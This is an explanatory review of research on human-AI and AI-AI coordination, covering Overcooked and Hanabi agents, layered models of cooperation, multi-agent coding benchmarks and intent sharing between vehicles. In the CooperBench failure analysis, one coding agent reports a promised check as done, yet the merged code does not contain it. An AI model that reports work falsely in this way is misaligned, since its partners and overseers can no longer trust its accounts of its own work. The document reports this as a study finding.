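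Recording human games takes time and money. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a varied group of artificial partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop its own conventions. They saved a copy of each agent as a beginner, at half its final score, and when fully trained, which gave 96 partners. A new agent then practised with all of these partners, which no longer learned, so only the new agent could adapt.

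In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the three alternatives, including one that had practised with a simulated person (*p* < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to all three.

The agent did much better when its training partners varied in skill. When Strouse and colleagues left out the less skilled versions, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human partner and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random.

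All these practice partners were still trained for the same goal, a high score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make only tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent puts onions in the tomato soup and spoils it.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent for many kitchen layouts, because habits such as "always go clockwise" are less useful when the layout keeps changing. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent practised only with itself, in kitchens made by a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different ones.

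They then had 80 people play in two difficult layouts, 40 in each. The new agent had never seen these layouts, while the main agents it was compared with had trained on them. It still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play (*p* < 0.001), but lower than E3T, a method in which the agent practises with a partly random partner and learns to predict that partner's actions. However, people rated the new agent as more cooperative than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues think it may have scored lower partly because it went along with people even when they played badly. In 100 unfamiliar kitchens with AI partners, both Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

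However, changing the environment does not remove every arbitrary choice. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a game with two goals, where both players must reach the same one. Moving the goals around in training leaves the choice between them arbitrary. With new partners and new goal positions, agents that had practised only with themselves scored about half as much as agents that had also practised with varied partners.

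Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They also trained their agent to predict what the game would look like one step later, which requires anticipating the partner's actions. In Overcooked, 73 people played with this agent and five other agents. Teams with the new agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation with AI partners, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was good, since a good partner was likely to add another. With a weak partner, it more often finished filling the other pot so at least one soup would start cooking.

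### What language models bring from their training

A language model is trained on much of what people write, so it may have learned many of their conventions before it plays any game. This knowledge could give models that have never played together shared focal points, but it can also mislead them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one lever paid slightly more than the rest, at 1.01 points, and another had a "big red arrow". Either lever would work if both players chose it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

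In another of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. Without a convention for what the light means, Bob will misread it about half the time, so using it earns 0 points on average. Removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points.

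The models often used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each model's written reasoning described its choice as the usual one. Some programs the models wrote for the game relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving every model the same short instruction to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equivalent one. The models playing directly then consistently removed the wall. As with other-play, this approach requires developers to agree on a general principle rather than on what the light means. But the instruction also made models too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played.

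Most of these models were about a year old, and those that wrote programs had only one attempt. Chirra and colleagues gave newer models up to two hours to write, test and revise a program that would then play a harder version of Overcooked without the model's help. In one of its kitchens, players have to develop a convention during the game. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 231 points when paired with themselves and 218 when paired with programs from separate runs. Conventional self-play agents had averaged 194 with themselves and −30 with each other.

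Programs written by models from different companies also worked well together. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens and its programs still beat all the earlier methods. The models also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves. Similar training data may help the models cooperate, much as a common culture helps strangers.

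Their Hanabi experiment separates written conventions from general skill. One test partner was a bot that follows conventions human players have published. The others were bots trained on records of human games. Scores are out of 25:

| Player | With the bot that follows published conventions | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, an earlier method that discourages reading hidden meanings into moves | 5.19 | 19.70 |
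| Claude Fable 5.1's program, without the conventions | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program, with the conventions | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| A neural network that learned partly from that program | 21.69 | 20.98 |

Reading the conventions helped a great deal with the partner that followed them. With the bots trained on human games, it made no consistent difference across the four models Chirra and colleagues tested. An explicit strategy is mainly useful with partners who use it, and many Hanabi players may not use this one.

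None of these language-model experiments used live human partners. Aharon and colleagues came closer by comparing more than 20 models with recorded answers from about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The people had answered 28 multiple-choice questions, sometimes explicitly aiming to match a stranger. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to favour options in the middle. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans brought them up to the human level or above it, but more reasoning did not help.

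The main measure was the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group give the same answer. If six out of ten people choose 50 and four choose 1, that chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 47%. A group of models can therefore score highly by agreeing with each other on an answer that few people would choose. Most of the models in the main analysis were also fairly old.

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked in which a person plays live with a language model and can type or talk to it. Because the two can explicitly agree on a strategy during play, their success would not show that they shared a strategy beforehand.

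### Shared strategy or adaptation?

A person and an AI agent who have never worked together can score well for several reasons. The agent may be skilled enough to do most of the work alone. It may observe the person and adapt, or the person may learn to adapt to it. Only some successful pairs will have compatible rules that they could also apply in a new situation.

The Overcooked results are mostly evidence of adaptation. Strouse and colleagues designed Fictitious Co-Play to follow a partner's lead, and people rated the newest agents highly for adapting to them. Conventions also play a part, though perhaps a limited one. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 2,349 of 5,000 moments (47%) from games with people in the ring-shaped kitchen clearly matched one particular convention.

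Another result fits the idea that people build up a strategy together. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over repeated games of Overcooked, while human-AI pairs stayed at about the same level. If people had only been getting used to the game, the human-AI pairs should have improved too. But they may have had less room to improve, because the AI agent was already trained.

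High cross-play scores between AI agents are ambiguous for a different reason. Jha and colleagues note that every training run might happen to produce an agent that goes clockwise. These agents would work well together without being able to adapt to anyone else. Jha and colleagues also paired agents from different training methods, which makes this less likely.

A better test would take away the chance to react. Suppose a person and an AI agent play together in several kitchens and then enter a new one, with a clockwise and an anticlockwise route that are equally good. Both have to choose a direction before they see the other move. Experimenters could compare these pairs with strangers who have had just as much practice, but with other partners:

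| First moves in the new kitchen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Familiar pairs and strangers both match about half the time | They had only been adapting to each other |
| Familiar pairs match more often than strangers | The pair has developed something that carries over |
| Both match well above half the time | They share a wider convention |

Even a match could occur because only the agent has learned which way its partner likes to go. Experimenters could test this by having half the people practise with an agent that prefers clockwise routes and half with one that prefers anticlockwise routes. If people's first moves in the new kitchen depend on which agent they expect to meet, they have learned something about their partner too.

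The kitchen should also be one where neither player can deliver soup alone, like the layouts chosen for *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026). A pair may deliver plenty of soup while constantly getting in each other's way, so experimenters could count collisions as well as soups, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) does in games with 40 people.

Adapting to whatever the driver does is itself a strategy, and it works well if she knows the car is doing this and goes ahead. If she is also waiting to adapt to the car, neither will move first, like the two followers in Geary and colleagues' lane-change simulations. The driver and the car are also unlikely to meet again, so they cannot develop a strategy over repeated merges. Unless the car can work out what she will do quickly enough to adapt within six seconds, it needs to have already learned the conventions of drivers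 on that road.

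## Does each layer depend on the one below?

A car that knows the conventions of a road may be able to merge without knowing anything about the intentions of the driver next to it. If so, the car and the driver share the fourth layer, strategy, without sharing the second, intentions. That would be evidence against the view that each layer depends on the one below it, in the order awareness, intentions, conflict resolution and strategy.

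### Two claims about the ladder

The layered picture combines two claims. The first is that each layer is necessary for the next, so agents can't share intentions, for example, unless they share awareness. The second is that each layer is sufficient for the next. Few people would defend the second claim outright, but an engineer who expects two agents to coordinate just because they have a chat channel is relying on it.

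Klein and colleagues defend a version of the first claim. They argue that joint activity depends on the parties' ability to predict each other's attitudes and actions, and that this ability depends on common ground.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, distinguish "hard" dependencies, which a joint activity requires, from "soft" ones, which can improve it. A driver who misses the car's indicator can still brake when the car starts to move across, so her need to know its plan is soft. One counterexample like this is enough to refute a claim of hard dependence, but a soft dependence can exist despite many.

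### Upper layers without lower ones

Agents can share a strategy without the two layers directly below it, intentions and conflict resolution. Drivers at a crossroads with traffic lights share a strategy, but they don't have to tell each other where they are going and have nothing to negotiate. AI agents can do something similar. Programs that language models wrote separately to play Overcooked worked well together, although the models had exchanged no messages. This kind of shared strategy does seem to require skill from each agent, because Chirra and colleagues found that weaker models' programs did worse, both with copies of themselves and with unfamiliar partners.

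Awareness is harder to do without. Suppose the driver and the car's planner both follow the rule that whoever is ahead goes first. If she thinks she is ahead and the planner calculates that the car is, both will go, even though they have the same strategy. They need to agree about who is ahead, but not about much else, such as how far back the next lorry is.

Agents can also resolve a conflict without sharing their intentions with each other, but whatever directs them needs that information. A roadside unit, for example, can direct two vehicles through a merge without either having the other's plan, as long as the unit has data on where both are and where they are heading.

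The remaining case is intentions without awareness. Suppose the car broadcasts its planned path to a driver who hasn't noticed that the slip road ends. She understands the path well enough to keep out of it. But she may take the manoeuvre for an ordinary lane change and expect the car to wait if she doesn't make room, although it has almost nowhere left to wait. She knows the car's plan, but without knowing that the slip road ends, she can't tell what the car will do if the plan fails.

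Dependence can also run in the other direction. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person depends on a guide dog to find the way, which creates a second dependency because the dog then needs the person to tell it where to go. Conventions can affect awareness in a similar way. Drivers at a merge pay attention to whose bumper is in front partly because they have a rule about it.

### Interaction instead of layers

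Some psychologists would reject the ladder altogether. *Interactive team cognition* (2013) bases its theory on three premises: team cognition is an activity rather than a property or a product, researchers should study it at the team level, and it cannot be separated from its context. According to *Team Cognition as Interaction*, the traditional alternative links team cognition to what individuals know and how that knowledge is distributed among them.

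If the theory is right, a team's awareness and intentions are both aspects of one continuing exchange, so the team doesn't first acquire awareness and then use it to form intentions. The simulated drone missions are good evidence for this, because the crews that coped best with surprises had a pilot who followed a script for exchanging information at the right time. A test of what each member knew at one moment would have missed most of this. A crew can also act on facts that no single member has put together, as long as the right person speaks up in time.

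The theory is less helpful for working out what to fix. If a crew misses a target, an engineer still needs to know whether the pilot didn't know the target's position or knew it and didn't share it. The content of messages matters as well as their timing, because a crew will still miss the target if well-timed messages give the wrong position.

Engineers have their own rival view, called coactive design. It grew out of a dispute about a different hierarchy, the ten "levels of automation" that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that these levels have no clear order. If a person can learn the options only from a computer's list, whoever makes the list may have more power than whoever picks from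 it, even though a computer that only lists options seems less autonomous than one that chooses.

They also object that levels make teamwork look like a sequence when most of it happens at the same time. At one level, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which assumes that the human has been monitoring it all along. Both objections apply to the layers of cooperation. At the merge, the driver watches the car, guesses its plan and starts to make room at more or less the same time. She also learns what the car intends from how it responds when she slows down.

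Coactive design starts from what each party needs from the others. It requires each party to be able to see enough of the others' state (observability), rely on their actions (predictability) and influence their behaviour (directability). These correspond roughly to awareness, to intentions or strategy, and to conflict resolution, but none of them comes first. The needs are also reciprocal. For a robot to take advice about its route, for example, its navigation software must be able to accept it.

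Even this approach keeps one element of order. In *Coactive Design*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues accept that an agent needs a minimum of independence before it can be a useful partner, because an agent that can't do its own job burdens the team. They deny only that more independence is always better.

### More autonomy, less awareness

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested this in a game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent have to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. They can't see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room they are in. The agent never makes a mistake, but it reports only that it has finished a task. Twenty-four students played with four versions of it:

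1. The person orders every action, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. One command covers several actions, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The person tells the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent decides where to search.
4. The person tells the agent once to achieve the goal, and it does everything else by itself.

As autonomy increased, the students found the agent less demanding to manage, but harder to follow and predict. Both trends were statistically significant. With the fourth version, the two players spent the most time holding blocks of the same colour, which was wasted effort, and the agent kept the person from entering rooms far more often than with any other version. Five of the ten lost blocks were also lost with this version. When asked which team performed best, 63% of the students chose the team with the third version and 17% chose the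 team with the fourth.

The effect on speed is much less certain, because the differences in completion time were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of participants were not fastest with the most autonomous version, but with four versions, 75% would be expected by chance.

The experiment shows that a capable partner can still be a poor teammate if it doesn't share what it is doing. It doesn't show which layer was missing, because the agent disclosed neither its present state nor its plans, and the students rated their awareness of both in a single question. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out communication, so the result also provides little evidence about a highly autonomous agent that explains itself.

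### Sharing information is not enough

The sufficiency claim is easier to test with teams of AI agents, because researchers can give every team the same information. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) did this with a store that all the agents in a team could use. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 simulated worlds, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in only 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none of 50. Model size didn't explain the differences, since the small GPT-5 nano coordinated in 45 of 49. Teams never succeeded jointly without coordinating. Not all the rates are stable, because GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 26 of 49 worlds in the original study but only 7 of 28 in a direct replication.

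A more explicit message may get better results. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents received a plan describing how other agents' changes would affect their own work. The most capable models adapted their code every time, and a small model did so 60% of the time. The small model's failures came from slips such as a stray edit, not from missing information. Timing also mattered. When several agents edited at once, warning them only after a clash worked no better than no coordination.

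### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether agents that can talk to each other also work well together. It has 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same program. For example, one agent may change how the program saves images while the other adds backups to the same code. The researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure the features were compatible. But in 77.3% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict if nobody coordinates them.

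Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. The two can message each other at any time but can't see each other's code. When they finish, the evaluation software merges their changes, resolves trivial conflicts such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all the tests.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Three other models also did worse in pairs, although the two Qwen models' success rates dropped less because they already did poorly alone. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

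The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but made no significant difference to success. Of the runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of the other runs. Agents also mentioned more line numbers and file names in runs without conflicts. These are correlations, so part of the difference may reflect better agents or easier tasks, though runs with early plans had fewer conflicts at nearly every level of difficulty.

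Khatua and colleagues explain the gap between conflicts and success by distinguishing spatial from semantic coordination. Agents coordinate spatially when they agree on who edits which lines, and semantically when they agree on what the combined code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines perfectly but never discussed the values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the program failed. The agents had resolved the conflict over space without a shared understanding of the program, so an upper layer can exist without a lower one but be of little use.

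The researchers then read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | One agent said where it would insert a set of global filters, and its partner wrote code as if they would not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported it as done, but the merged code did not contain it |
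| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked its partner which approach it preferred and got no answer |

In about three quarters of these failures, an agent had announced a plan or made a promise before things went wrong. This is strong evidence that sharing intentions is not enough. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the sample is small, a run can fail for several reasons, and the researchers had to judge which reason mattered most.

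The two agents also had no way to check each other's promises. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that models learn in training to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with a user who may be trying to mislead them but unhelpful with an honest partner. The successful pairs tended to make specific commitments, such as exact line ranges, and to confirm the division of work on both sides.

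### Do newer models still have the problem?

The models in that study date from 2025. Newer models solve far more of the tasks, but pairs without extra support still tend to do worse than a single agent. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 of 47 tasks, while two equal partners completed 13. With GPT-5.5 on a larger set, pairs that could exchange code completed 277 of 469 tasks (59.1%), still fewer than the single agent. A team with a lead agent completed 349 (74.4%), more than the single agent.

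Results depend heavily on how the agents can work together. In CooperBench's own comparison on 50 tasks, pairs that could only send messages completed 13, a single agent completed 24, and pairs that could also exchange code through Git, a version control tool, completed 28. Sharing code also creates new ways to fail. CooperBench (2026) reports that in a run with GPT-5.5, two agents sometimes copied each other's work until both had the same solution, which contained only one of the features. Using a lead agent avoided this, but the whole team failed if the lead combined the parts badly.

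Du and colleagues also audited the benchmark and excluded 183 of the 652 tasks. In one, the instructions allowed a program to return "GET, HEAD" as a single value, but the test required two separate values. Faults like this make all absolute scores too low. They probably matter less for the comparison between one agent and two, since both were scored on the same tests.

### Promises that software can check

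If agents fail because they don't act on what they have told each other, one remedy is to stop relying on them to remember it. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, built a protocol for two agents in the game Minecraft, each of which has information that the other lacks. Suppose agent A sees an order for a crafting table, while agent B knows which of them has to make it. If B has to make it, A should hand over planks. If A has to, it should hand over the finished table. The exchange goes as follows:

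1. A sends a proposal in a compact code, with its own steps and the steps it wants B to take.
2. B accepts, refuses or suggests an alternative. If B suggests one, A revises its proposal.
3. The software checks that both sides mean the same handover and that neither is waiting for the other in a circle. If so, they have a commitment.
4. A now owes the delivery. B owes nothing until the software has checked B's inventory and confirmed that the goods have arrived.
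5. At the end, the software checks separately whether the agents kept the commitment and whether they completed the original task.

This lets a computer verify the duties that partners have in theories of joint intention. Let *H* mean that B has received the goods and *T* that the promised final result exists. The agents have kept their commitment if *H* and *T* are both true. The task is complete only if the right agent also did the work.

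Using a small model running locally, agents completed all 128 test tasks with either the compact protocol or ordinary messages. The protocol reduced the median time to reach a commitment from 7.13 to 2.27 seconds. A more verbose structured format took 7.07 seconds, so the time saved came mainly from shorter messages. In another comparison, agents completed 98.1% of tasks from unfamiliar templates when they committed to several steps at once, up from 91.3% when they committed to one, and they made fewer decisions.

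In the most informative result for the ladder, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave agents false feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents kept all 403 commitments they formed and delivered the product, but none of the 480 trials met the original task. When agents had to work out the assignment from a written description, they had faithfully carried out the wrong assignment in 2,181 of the 2,198 task failures that followed a commitment. Agents can thus form and keep a joint commitment while mistaken about a relevant fact, but keeping it won't correct the mistake.

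GenCoord's conditions are narrower than those of most real work. Its two agents have the same skills, their messages always arrive, and nothing in their environment changes unless they change it. Long commitments could be a disadvantage where plans often have to change.

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a larger problem, in which a lead agent and three workers build a whole program. The workers communicate only through two kinds of structured record, not free-form messages, and the software that runs the agents can act on these records.

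The first kind holds findings. If one worker discovers that a function returns nothing for an unknown user, it records this along with the function's name. The software then shows the finding to any other worker that opens that function. A worker can attach a small test to a finding so that the software can check it and withdraw it if it stops being true.

The second kind is a contract, which describes how other parts of the program can use a module. The software generates an empty placeholder from the contract, so colleagues can start writing code that uses the module before it exists. When the author submits the real code, the software compares it with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If the contract changes, anyone whose code relies on the changed part must read the new version before finishing. Contracts target both main failures in CooperBench by making agents less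 likely to overlook a partner's plan or break a promise unnoticed.

Across five models and three benchmarks, teams using AECP scored 28.2% higher on average than teams with free-form messages, and 10.6% higher than single agents. They were also 16.5% faster than the free-form teams, but they used 46% more tokens than single agents. The average share of tests passed on one of the benchmarks, Doc2Repo, shows how much the benefit varies:

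| Model | One agent | Team with free-form messages | Team with AECP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, AECP recovered nearly everything that the free-form team had lost but did no better than a single agent. On another benchmark, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent did best on easy tasks, and AECP did best on hard ones. The contract check compares the form of the code without running it, so it can miss a function that accepts the right inputs and returns the right type of result but calculates the wrong answer.

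Checkable rules may also help agents share a strategy. After repeated failures, agents in Du and colleagues' system can propose rules, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes an interface. New agents that had not helped make the rules passed 25.4% of test cases without them, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, but it suggests that agents can know a rule without reliably following it.

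### A looser kind of dependence

These results fit a looser claim than the ladder. Agents can often skip a whole layer, but any rule, promise or division of work they use depends on particular facts, and they are likely to fail if they get those facts wrong. The driver and the car may need to know which of them is ahead, and the Minecraft agents needed to know who had to do the crafting.

It is still unclear how much each layer contributes, because none of these experiments added or removed all four layers separately. Xue and colleagues came closest by adding shared findings first and contracts second. Token use fell by 25.5% at the first step and by another 13.2% at the second, but they did not report how each step affected code quality. The first step also gave the workers a common workspace, which may account for some of the reduction.

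It is also unclear how far the results apply to human-AI teams. Only the blocks game and the drone missions involved people, who may be better than AI agents at noticing when a partner has misunderstood them. The agents in all of these experiments also shared a goal, so none had a reason to withhold a plan or make a promise it did not intend to keep.

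## Does disclosing plans make machines safer around each other?

Pairs of coding agents often failed even after telling each other their plans. Vehicles can use each other's plans for the simpler task of predicting where another vehicle will be in a few seconds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second and will start braking at 4 metres per second squared in one second's time. A follower that knows only its current speed will expect it to cover 25 × 3 = 75 metres in the next three seconds. In fact, the car covers 25 metres in the first second and

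25 × 2 − ½ × 4 × 2² = 42 metres

in the next two, or 67 metres in total. Intent sharing removes this 8-metre error. The error grows with the square of the braking time, so a five-second prediction would be wrong by 32 metres. Knowing the car's acceleration wouldn't help, because it is still zero when the follower makes its prediction.

At the merge, 8 metres is longer than most cars. If the driver in the main lane is about to slow down and the automated car has this information, it can plan for a larger gap in front of her. Without it, the car may drop back unnecessarily.

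A following car would detect the braking before the full three seconds had passed, since its own sensors and the next status message would both show it. A shared plan mainly lets it brake sooner. If two cars brake equally hard from 25 metres per second, but the one behind starts half a second later, it ends up 12.5 metres closer to the car in front. A follower that gets the plan in time can keep those 12.5 metres as a safety margin. If it drives 12.5 metres closer instead, the road carries more traffic but is no safer.

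### More successful lane changes

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated a six-lane motorway on which automated vehicles negotiate lane changes. In one version, each vehicle assumed its nearest neighbours would keep their current speed. In the other, it had access to the planned paths of the vehicles around it.

| Vehicles per km of lane | Prediction | Successful lane changes per vehicle per hour | Unsuccessful attempts per vehicle per hour | Success rate |
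|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Constant speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 15 | Planned paths | 4.4 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 25 | Constant speed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 41% |
| 25 | Planned paths | 6.2 | 1.6 | 79% |

The success rate rose mainly because vehicles made fewer failed attempts. In lighter traffic, they completed only slightly more lane changes than before, but their failures fell by more than three quarters. The results were similar when a stationary vehicle blocked one lane.

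A failure here means that a vehicle abandoned its lane change. Another vehicle may have slowed down unnecessarily, so fewer failures mean less disruption, but the simulation doesn't show whether there would be fewer collisions.

The comparison also gives intent sharing an advantage. Assuming constant speed is a crude way to forecast. Assuming constant acceleration gave similar results, but a forecast based on machine learning might do better. The vehicles knew each other's plans almost perfectly, because the researchers calculated future paths with the same rules that moved the vehicles in the simulation. These calculations also covered every vehicle up to 500 metres ahead, while the constant-speed version covered only the nearest ones, so some of the improvement may have come from looking further ahead.

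### Saving time or preventing crashes

*Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with real cars at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. A driver in a stopped car waited to join a main road while another car approached at about 13 metres per second. A computer in the waiting car beeped when it could no longer guarantee that there was time to pull out in front.

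The approaching car sent limits on its motion rather than an exact path, for example that it would stay within about half a metre per second of its current speed for the next ten seconds. This format also suits human drivers, who rarely hold a speed exactly. The limits can narrow a prediction a great deal. If a car's speed will stay between 24 and 26 metres per second, it will cover between 72 and 78 metres in three seconds. Without such limits, a cautious receiver has to allow for everything the car can physically do. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3 could cover between 39 and 88.5 metres in the same time.

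The warning system compares two times:

- *T*₀ is the latest time at which the merging driver would clear the stretch of road that both cars need, judging by how that driver has merged before.
- *T*₁ is the earliest time at which the approaching car could reach that stretch.

The system warns the driver if *T*₀ ≥ *T*₁. If the approaching car sends only its status, the system has to assume that the car will accelerate as hard as it can, which makes both *T*₁ and the warning earlier.

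Sharing intent gave the waiting driver up to 2.2 seconds longer to pull out. When the approaching car was on cruise control, the warning came 3.4 seconds into the trial, instead of 2.7 seconds with status messages alone. When the approaching driver was slowing down, it came after 5.0 seconds instead of 2.8. Drivers who set off before the warning always merged without a conflict, but a system using only status messages would have prevented the same conflicts by warning them earlier.

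Disclosing plans can prevent crashes when the machine receiving them is less cautious. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car by trial and error to merge onto a main road, where another car would hold its speed, change lanes, speed up or slow down. They trained the merging car five times with access to the other car's intention and five times without. None of the policies it learned with the intention crashed. Of the five it learned without it, one crashed when the other car held its speed, and one or two crashed when the other car slowed down, depending on the timing.

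Five training runs are too few to estimate a crash rate, and the main-road car always did what it had announced. But the two studies are compatible, because a receiver that already allows for the worst case saves time by knowing the other machine's plan, while one that takes risks may become safer.

### When messages arrive late

A plan also stays useful for longer than a status report. If every message from a braking car arrives two seconds late, a follower that receives only status messages gets the first report of braking when the car has already slowed from 25 to 17 metres per second. A plan sent two seconds before the car brakes arrives as the braking begins.

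Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, tested this at Clemson University with one real electric car. It drove along a 230-metre test lane behind a simulated car that repeatedly sped up and braked. In half of the scenarios, another simulated car followed the real one. The messages arrived up to two seconds late. The researchers compared three ways of controlling the real car:

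- **Status sharing.** The car assumes that the vehicle in front will keep its present acceleration.
- **Intent sharing.** The car receives a new 16-second plan 20 times a second and uses it as it stands.
- **Intent sharing with delay correction.** The car checks when the message was sent and skips the part of the plan that is already in the past. If it reaches the end of the plan, it assumes that the vehicle in front has stopped.

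They ran 13 delay scenarios with two cars and 13 with three. The changes in the table are relative to the same controller without delays, and the gap is a root-mean-square average:

| Controller | Trials with a crash (two cars / three cars) | Change in gap | Change in speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status sharing | 7 / 7 | −44.4% to −2.9% | −9.3% to +92.9% |
| Intent sharing | 0 / 0 | −0.3% to +2.7% | +0.01% to +4.8% |
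| Intent sharing with delay correction | 0 / 0 | −21.9% to +0.03% | −14.8% to +1.3% |

With status sharing, the car crashed frequently once delays exceeded about one second. Correcting for the delay brought no clear benefit over plain intent sharing. With the correction, the gap shrank more, and the car sometimes had to accelerate and brake harder. A plan that is two seconds old still covers the next 14 seconds, so the correction might matter more with longer delays.

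A "crash" in this study meant that the real car came too close to a car that existed only in software. The real car's sensors could not detect the simulated one, so it relied entirely on messages. On a real road, radar or a camera would usually show that the vehicle in front was braking, even if the messages were late. The study is therefore good evidence that a machine that depends on messages is safer when it receives plans rather than status reports, but it doesn't show how often ordinary connected cars would crash. Gupta and colleagues also point out that collisions remain possible if messages stop, plans are inaccurate or a vehicle makes an emergency manoeuvre. They did not test lane changes or junctions.

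Wang and colleagues measured how often messages were lost on two public highways in Michigan. On a rural section, most messages got through at distances of up to about 200 metres, but on an urban section the losses began at shorter distances and rose more sharply. In a simulated merge, frequent repetition made up for most of the losses. When the approaching car sent its plan ten times a second, the timing of the warning hardly changed even if only 20% of the messages arrived.

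Sending more messages can also make things worse, because they all compete for the same radio channel. Sabet (2026), in *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, found this with delivery drones and similar aircraft by testing the radios on six real drones and simulating much denser traffic. Neighbours received 82–85% of each other's messages at 50 drones per square kilometre, but only 31% at 250.

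### Drivers who cannot broadcast a plan

The human driver at the merge has no device that broadcasts her plan, so the automated car has to infer it from how she drives. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, combine shared and inferred intentions at a simulated crossroads without traffic lights. Every tenth of a second, the automated car at the front of each lane does the following:

1. It looks at the recent movements of nearby human drivers and predicts whether each will keep moving, whether they will enter the junction within a second and whether they drive aggressively.
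2. It chooses "stop" or "go" and sends this choice to the other automated cars.
3. It ranks all the "go" requests it knows of, mainly by waiting time and queue length. If its own request conflicts with one that ranks higher, or with a human driver's likely path, it changes to "stop".

In the main test, half of the 90 vehicles in each run had human drivers. Over 45 runs, 0.10% of vehicles (about 4) were involved in a collision. When the automated cars could not exchange their intentions, this rose to 1.22% (about 49), and the share of vehicles that got through the junction fell from 97.5% to 90.8%.

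Fan and colleagues tested the predictions separately, in traffic where 65% of the human drivers were hesitant. Without the predictions, the share of vehicles in collisions rose from 0.09% to 0.34%, and the average time to cross rose from 43.9 to 49.9 seconds. The increase in collisions was smaller than in the other test, but the traffic differed, so the comparison doesn't show that shared intentions matter more than inferred ones.

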